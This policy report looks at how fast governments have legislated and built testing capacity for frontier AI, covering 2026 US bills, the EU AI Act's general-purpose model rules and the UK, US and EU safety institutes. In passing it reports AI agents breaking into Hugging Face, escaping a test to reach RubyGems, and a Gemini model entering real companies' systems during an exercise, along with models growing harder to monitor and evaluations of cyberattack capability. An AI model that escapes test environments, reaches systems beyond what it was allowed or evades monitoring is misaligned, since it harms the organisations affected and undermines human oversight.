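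Having legislative text already drafted seems to have shortened the time between crisis and law, but four cases are too few to prove it. Other differences between the cases may also explain the timing. The attacks of 2001 caused more fear than an accounting fraud, and banking reform was more complicated than the legislation that followed either.

These cases also overstate how often crises produce laws, because each of them ended in one. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Congress had been debating wider background checks for gun buyers since 1999, and polls found that around 90% of Americans supported them. A bipartisan proposal still failed in the Senate in 2013, because a minority could block it and it won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Congress did not pass a significant gun law until June 2022, a month after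 another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas.

### Congress before the July incident

Much of the AI legislation that Congress considered in 2026 was written before the crisis that drew attention to it. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their methods for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. The draft would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

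Part of the draft came from earlier bills. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it took text from a longstanding proposal to give CAISI a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a separate bill on CAISI in late June, also before the July incident.

A draft bill was ready, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

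The executive branch moved much faster that month. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that officials learned Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to suspend access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of June, while the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft.

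### Two bills in a week

In mid-July, Hugging Face announced a break-in and blamed an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI then said its own models were responsible, and California later sued OpenAI over the break-in. The damage was small compared with the disasters that led to the older laws, so this was a focusing event mainly because of what it suggested about future systems.

On 23 July, about a week after Hugging Face's announcement, House members introduced two bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Under their bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The cybersecurity agency CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the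 law covered.

The other bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had developed from their June draft. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information about it and report serious safety incidents. Larger developers would also need a safety framework and an annual audit, and the very largest would have to give licensed outside experts ongoing access to check whether their precautions were adequate.

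The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only if the Secretary made a new finding of danger. A company could demand a quick hearing and then go to court.

The FRONTIER Act would also become the only law under which federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president would have less room to improvise with older laws. This exclusivity is hard to reconcile with the Lieu–Moran bill, which would give a similar power to a different department.

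*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, compares the FRONTIER Act with the draft from seven weeks earlier. The sponsors cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, closed a gap that would have exempted a well-funded developer with no revenue, and added the power to suspend a model. They also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. The new office in the Commerce Department would have no budget of its own and no power to investigate incidents beyond what companies report.

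Seven weeks is fast for Congress, and it was possible because the sponsors were revising a long document that outsiders had already criticised. The break-in may have encouraged them to add stronger powers, but the bill would probably have existed without it.

### The September push

Another shock came in early September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products might threaten humanity's survival. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then asked Senate leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier. The bill would set up a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. According to Winter and Bullock, nobody in Washington had thought it likely to pass. In their letter to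 the leadership, the senators cited the summer's incidents as proof of the danger.

Other lawmakers made similar appeals. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) quotes a letter in which ten House members called the incidents "warning shots" and pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. On the same day, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition that asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by government rather than by companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let officials block unsafe models.

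The people who controlled Congress's timetable were not persuaded. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that AI companies could regulate themselves, while President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would "get any traction". According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay a six-week recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. He had already signalled that the House would not act before the recess, which was due to end after the midterm elections. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the bills had reached the House floor.

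Solender suggests that the two parties now cooperate most often in crises, citing the large infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that followed the pandemic and the Capitol attack of January 2021. Only the gun law was a direct response to a particular event of the kind Birkland studied. The other two suggest that a general sense of crisis can help bills that legislators already wanted. That is less encouraging for AI safety, where the president and the Speaker opposed the whole idea.

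### The midterm elections and the rival House plans

The November elections changed the politics more than the break-in had. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main campaign issue, but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Johnson will no longer be able to keep bills off the House floor, but Trump can still veto them until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

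Supporters of regulation also disagree about whether states should be able to add their own rules. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would do the same but prevent states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, while the SAFE AI Act would let them go further. Jacobs and Beyer had signed the September letter alongside Obernolte and Trahan.

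| Proposal | First public | Main federal power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | Energy Department tests advanced AI | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Commerce Department oversees safety frameworks | Never introduced as a whole |
| Lieu–Moran shutdown bill | July 2026 | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Not passed |
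| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Commerce can suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | Emergency power to stop dangerous models | Outline only |

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but committees will have to approve it again.

Legislators introduced bills within about a week of the break-in, but none had become law after four and a half months. It is too early to call this a failure, since three of the four older laws took longer. If Congress acted as quickly as it did after Enron, a law would pass in March 2027, and at the pace of Dodd–Frank it would pass in May 2028. The comparison with Sandy Hook is less hopeful, because in 2026 Congress again had draft legislation but lacked the political will to pass it.

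### What a ready draft is worth on each timeline

Suppose a serious AI incident in July 2027 persuades Congress to act. Congress might pass a law in eight months if a good draft were ready, as it did in 1938 and 2002, or in 22 months if not, as it did after 2008. Federal agencies would need about six more months to write the detailed rules, which is the deadline the FRONTIER Act would set for its most important ones. The law would therefore take full effect in September 2028 with a draft ready, or in November 2029 without one. If transformative AI arrived at the start of 2029, the law would be in force only if the draft had been ready. If it arrived in 2040, the law would have been in force for a decade either way, and the 14-month difference would hardly matter.

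A draft is less likely to be used on a short timeline, though. If a window for legislation has a 10% chance of opening each year, the chance of at least one is 19% over two years and about 75% over thirteen. Preparation is still more likely to be decisive if AI arrives early. A draft takes little more than the time of a few experts, so it seems worth writing on either timeline.

Drafts written for a distant crisis need regular revision. The revenue threshold in the Great American AI Act was out of date within seven weeks, and a definition based on computing power could become almost as outdated over ten years. On a long timeline, drafters have time to correct such mistakes and look for evidence that their rules would work. They also have more reason to do so, because a badly designed statute may last for decades.

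The danger on a short timeline is that a weak bill passes before a stronger one. In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could close the policy window before Congress passed anything better. Legislators who expect transformative AI in 2040 can treat a modest law as a first step. The drug law of 1938 turned out to be one, but the next step took 24 years and another disaster. Legislators who expect transformative AI in 2029 may get only one attempt, but they still have to weigh a weak law against the possibility of getting none, as happened after Sandy Hook.

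A strategy that relies on crises also depends on a survivable one coming early enough. AI systems might cause only minor incidents until one causes a catastrophe, leaving Congress no time to respond. Trigger clauses would reduce this risk only if Congress passed them without waiting for a worse incident than the one in July.

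## How the EU AI Act was rewritten to cover general-purpose models

The EU was already negotiating an AI law when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the Commission had designed the bill for a different kind of AI. Legislators spent the next year rewriting it, and the duties they added for models like the one behind ChatGPT have applied since August 2025.

### Four levels of risk

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* on 21 April 2021. It aimed to address "risks of specific uses of AI" and sorted those uses into four levels of risk. It would have banned a few practices, such as government schemes that score citizens on their behaviour. Companies that sold AI for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, would have had to manage risks, keep records and provide for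 human oversight. Companies that offered chatbots would have had to tell people they were talking to a machine. Most other software, including spam filters, would have faced no new duties.

A system's risk level depended largely on its *intended purpose*, the use its developer specified. This works well for a program sold to screen CVs but badly for a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced less than a year earlier and which could screen CVs, filter spam or hold a conversation. If the developer specified no particular use, the model did not clearly belong at any level. An employer who adapted it to screen applicants could have become responsible for the high-risk duties without having access to the training data or any way to fix the underlying model.

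The proposal never mentioned general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, pointed out the gap within months.

### From the Council's drafts to the December 2023 deal

The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament must agree on most EU laws. Governments take six-month turns chairing the Council, and three in a row proposed different ways to handle general-purpose AI.

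In November 2021 Slovenia proposed that the Act should cover a general-purpose system only when someone used it for a regulated purpose, and that the duties should fall on that person. In May 2022 France proposed that developers whose systems could serve high-risk uses should meet many of the high-risk requirements themselves, unless they had ruled out such uses in good faith. The Czech version, which the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, kept the French idea in principle but let the Commission decide later how the requirements would apply.

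ChatGPT had come out six days earlier. Governments had therefore been debating general-purpose AI for a year before most voters heard of it, but they had postponed the hardest decisions.

Parliament had hoped to vote around the end of 2022, but its members were still negotiating when ChatGPT became popular, so they could respond to it. On 14 June 2023 they voted 499 to 28 for a position that included duties for *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Every developer of such a model would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, test and document the model, and register it in an EU database.

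These duties nearly failed at the last stage. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted to regulate uses of AI and let developers follow codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany hoped to compete with the leading American companies, and both had lobbied against strict rules for models. France had proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI 18 months earlier, before Mistral existed. Other considerations may have mattered, but this looks like a fast example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulation became harder once French and German companies had something to lose.

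Parliament's negotiators refused to give up the duties. But both sides had reason to compromise, because a European election was due in June 2024 and a long delay could have put the whole law at risk. They reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. The duties remained binding, but the heaviest would apply only to the most capable models, and developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied.

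### Two tiers of duties

The final Act keeps the 2021 system for particular uses and adds a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which has two tiers.

The lower tier covers nearly all general-purpose models on the EU market. Their developers must document how they built the models, give useful information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties.

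The upper tier covers models with *systemic risk*, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The threshold becomes a less accurate guide to capability as training methods improve. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

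Developers of these models have four further duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the *AI Office*, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

Parliament had wanted every foundation-model developer to reduce risks, so the deal was a concession to France, Germany and Italy. The deal was also easier to enforce, because few companies train models at that scale.

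### Nine months to write the Code

The Act describes the upper-tier duties in a few sentences that don't specify how much testing is enough. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting at the AI Office's invitation. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society commented on successive drafts.

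Experts began drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models on 30 September 2024 and finished on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. This left developers 23 days before their obligations began. In early July, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act, but the Commission refused.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It calls for developers to write a safety framework that defines unacceptable levels of risk, and to give the AI Office a report on each model before release. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

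More than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, had signed the Code by the time the duties applied. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went further than the Act, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A developer that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must find another way to show that it meets them.

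The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that codes have "limited legal effect" and that signing one creates no presumption that a company is obeying the law. The AI Office could therefore still act if a code were weak, but signing gives companies less certainty than they may have hoped.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed a large part of the Act. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, after companies and national governments complained that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

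| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
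| Full compliance for models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the duties on general-purpose models. It made only one minor change to the rules on the Code for these models. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate and can no longer approve it through a formal legal act. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and lets the Office inspect premises in the EU when it investigates those products.

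As a result, the model duties took effect well before the high-risk duties, even though legislators added the model duties later. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. A company that sells CV-screening software will not have its main duties until December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. One likely reason is that a small group of experts could finish a code in nine months, while the high-risk rules depended on standards that took longer to set.

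The Omnibus is also evidence that the EU can amend the Act quickly. It took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. It added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, because such systems had spread since the Act passed. But postponing duties is easier than creating them, especially when industry and governments both want the delay.

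### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, model developers had duties that the European Commission could not enforce with fines. The Commission used that year to hold what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and says these remain its first choice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before that first year ended.

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

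The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, including extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests covered how developers protected models against security threats, whether outsiders could test the models, and how developers monitored them after release.

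The Office then turned to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems, including the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies had volunteered documents about these incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office found the documents insufficient and demanded more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that by November the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, as well as about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

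Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission admitted OpenAI had not reported an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI had a duty to report the incident, but failure to do so could not yet be punished. This suggests that a year of duties without penalties did not secure full compliance, even from a company that had signed the Code.

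As of late November 2026, the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced a fine or recall under the model rules. That month, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further, up to fines and removal from the market, if the answers were unsatisfactory. They also wanted the EU to check what developers say about their own models, since the strictest duties rely on companies' declarations. That would be a lot of work for an evaluation unit that had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

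### Just in time or nearly too late

Whether the rewrite was fast depends on the starting point. This table counts completed months.

| Step | Time since the proposal (April 2021) | Time since ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | 2 years 1 month | 6 months |
| Political deal, December 2023 | 2 years 7 months | 1 year |
| Entry into force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months | 1 year 8 months |
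| First bans on AI practices, February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | 2 years 2 months |
| First model duties, August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | 2 years 8 months |
| Power to enforce them, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 3 years 8 months |

On a favourable reading, the Act shows that legislators can adapt a bill already in progress to an unexpected development. If the EU had started from nothing when ChatGPT appeared and taken the same four years and three months to get from a proposal to the first model duties, those duties would have applied in March 2027, with enforcement a year later. Having a bill open saved at least 19 months, and more if one counts the time the Commission would have needed to draft a proposal. People who favour slow institution-building can reasonably claim this as a success, because work that began before ChatGPT existed produced binding rules for it within three years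 of its release.

The record looks less favourable if it is measured from July 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, not yet president of the Commission, promised AI legislation. The first duties on models came six years later. In the meantime, the proposal had omitted the kind of model that now matters most, the Council had postponed the details, and three large governments had tried to remove the binding rules weeks before the deal. Enforcement began only after models had started breaking into real companies' systems.

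Both readings fit the dates, but the favourable one depends a lot on lucky timing, since ChatGPT appeared while Parliament could still change its position. If it had appeared in the summer of 2024, just after the final votes, the EU would have had to pass an amending law while companies already selling such models opposed it. That would probably have taken longer than the eight months the Omnibus took.

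The episode also shows why lead time is hard to state as a single number. For rules on general-purpose models, it was over four years from the first proposal but less than three from the event that made them urgent. Someone with short timelines might conclude that the EU and other governments should always have a broad AI bill under negotiation, so that they can amend it when something unexpected happens. That could work, but it would also give companies more time to lobby for weaker rules.

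### What could change and what could not

Legislators managed the rewrite partly by adding a separate chapter for general-purpose models instead of fitting them into the four levels of risk. This let them keep years of agreed text on hiring, credit and policing. Negotiators were also already familiar with general-purpose AI from the Council's earlier drafts. Leaving the detail to a code of practice made agreement easier too, since governments that opposed strict rules could hope to influence the code later.

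The Act's basis in product-safety law proved much harder to change. Its duties apply to models that developers place on the EU market, and it largely exempts research and testing before then. This became a problem in 2026, when several of the worst incidents happened during tests. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity exercise, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the test.

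The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that experts had not settled how the AI Office can use its powers before a developer releases a model. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is debatable whether a simulated test becomes a real-world test when an agent escapes the simulation. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiators on the Act, thinks the Commission has the powers it needs but must give the AI Office more money, expertise and political support.

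Because the Act focuses on models rather than companies, a developer can respond to an investigation by saying it has shut down the model in question and now uses another, as Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, noted. The Code reduces this problem because a safety framework covers a company's procedures as well as a single model, but only signatories have committed to follow the Code.

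The gap would be widest for a company that kept its best model for its own research, a use that the FRONTIER Act would cover in the United States. The Commission could argue that the AI Act's duties already apply to such a model if the company plans to release it. If the company never does, the AI Office might have no clear power over the model.

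## How fast governments built technical expertise in AI safety

The EU's AI Office can now test models itself, but only if it employs people who know how. Winter and Bullock argue for starting early because they assume that finding such people takes years. The teams that Britain, the United States and the EU have built since 2023 are the best available evidence of how long it takes.

### Ten months to a first test

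Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023, modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the next month, and each agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States founded an institute with the same name. The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024 and gave it responsibilities beyond testing.

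| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Early budget | £100 million | About a tenth of Britain's | Within the Commission's budget |
| Budget in 2026 | £66 million a year | About $15 million | Within the Commission's budget |
| Technical staff | Over 30 at an early stage, over 100 by 2026 | Total staff under a third of Britain's in 2026 | 36 in the evaluation unit in July 2026 |
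| First known model test | By February 2024, after 10 months | By November 2024, after about a year | Gained the power to test in August 2026, after two and a half years |
| Legal right to test models | No, companies must agree | No, companies must agree | Yes, since August 2026 |

The British staff numbers come from the AI Security Institute itself and may be slightly high. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, reports only about 100 employees in total.

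The UK AI Safety Institute's first known test was of Gemini Ultra, which Google released in February 2024. Two people with knowledge of the test told TIME that it found no significant new risks. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release.

The American institute, now called CAISI, signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and soon began testing models jointly with the British institute. It has had little money, but NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

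Several Asian governments also announced institutes quickly, mostly by assigning the work to existing organisations. Japan put its institute inside a government IT agency in February 2024, and Singapore chose a university research centre that May. South Korea followed in November 2024 with an institute inside a state electronics laboratory. China presented an association of existing universities and research bodies in February 2025. But an institute's founding date does not reliably indicate what it can do. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it.

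### Why Britain moved faster

Britain committed substantial funding when it still had few results. The money paid for staff and grants, and the institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

The institute also had the prime minister's support. Sunak negotiated the first access deal in person, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, later also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. That support continued after a change of governing party in 2024 and another change of prime minister in July 2026. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That increase is more than ten times CAISI's funding for the year.

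The institute hired well-known people early. Leung had led OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Researchers who might never have considered the civil service could expect to work with people they respected.

Pay probably explains less than it seems to. The British institute pays staff below the senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), far more than most British civil servants earn. But the ordinary US federal pay scale also reaches about $195,000 in Washington, according to IFP, an American think tank, and CAISI's parent agency can pay senior scientists more under special rules. Neither institute can match AI companies' pay. Many of the British staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and some called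 the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not plan to stay permanently.

CAISI's main problem was that it could afford only a limited number of people. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power.

### What held back the United States and the EU

IFP thinks CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration asks of it in the AI Action Plan. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos appeared. In June 2026 some members of the House science committee wanted to authorise more than $20 million, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a procedural rule limited the committee's CAISI bill to that amount.

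Congress was one obstacle to funding CAISI, and the administration was another. NIST, the standards agency that contains CAISI, has about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories, and its leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. They could have moved money to CAISI within months if the administration had made it a priority.

The EU set up its AI Office before the AI Act came into force, but the Act did not let the Office demand access to a model until August 2026. At that point the Office had roughly one evaluator for each company that received its first requests for information. The EU still has too few experts to match its legal powers. Britain has more, but it has no legal right to make a company give them access to its model.

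### The test of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Six days later, Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes two kinds of test.

In the simpler kind of challenge, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag" to prove it got in. No model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

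These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company takes many steps in sequence. The institute had therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, beginning with reconnaissance, and the institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos access to the network, told it to attack, and counted the steps it completed in each of ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

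Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, so most of the improvement came from the three successes. With only ten attempts, the results are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

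The simulation was also easier than many real targets. It had no human defenders, lacked common security tools, and did not penalize Mythos for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation focused on industrial equipment. Because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

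The immediate result in Britain was advice from the institute, which urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs, and referred them to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute had no power to restrict the model.

The American response was more hurried. The White House set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. CISA, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. When Ball and Frazier proposed voluntary testing in May, their independent evidence of the danger came from the British institute.

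The institute had been developing tests of cyber skills since 2023, so six days understates its lead time. It also has to keep replacing those tests. The expert challenges went from impossible to mostly solved in about a year, and the institute expects simulations without defences to become too easy to tell the best models apart. IFP's plan assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major changes, so CAISI could hire most of its engineers at the start and move them to other work later. The British experience suggests that CAISI would probably need them for longer.

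### Renaming and turnover

Both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias or free speech. The practical effect seems to have been modest, since the institute still published a study that year on how chatbots can change people's political opinions.

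The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into CAISI and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. NIST lists among CAISI's duties guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That is an odd duty for a testing body, but the new mission may have helped it survive under an administration hostile to its predecessor's name and purpose.

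In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that observers attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although an official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) called the delay in finding a permanent director "dangerous".

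In June the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let publication resume where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He noted that the June executive order had given a classified testing process to the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and urged the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA. CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt was either incomplete or temporary.

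Keeping experts did not guarantee that they would influence decisions. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Fable model days before the Commerce Department restricted it. Yet Transformer reported that the test results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders close to the president.

Britain's AI Security Institute had turnover too. An interim director took over in September 2025, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would step back from both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. By November the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

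Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on the day it appeared. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the letter's conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although the institute was highly uncertain about this. The institute benefits greatly from having a prime minister who relays its findings, but a less interested successor could stop doing so without changing any law.

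### What companies agree to

The British institute ran into the limits of voluntary access almost immediately. In 2023 officials asked the companies for model weights, which would have let them examine the models more deeply than they could by sending messages. The companies refused, partly because other governments might then demand the same. The officials dropped the request because they could run the tests they wanted without weights and thought staying on good terms with the companies was more important.

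They still worried that a company might watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The two sides agreed that companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. For example, they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives expert help with the first can probably do the same with the second.

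Access has deepened in some respects since then. NIST says that developers often provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings. The British institute's level of access is less clear. It claims "privileged access" to companies' development methods, but the New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how companies train and create the leading models.

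Irving told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every risk, and that some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies. Tests may therefore alert governments to a danger, but governments should not treat a clean result as proof that a model is safe, even when they have good access to it.

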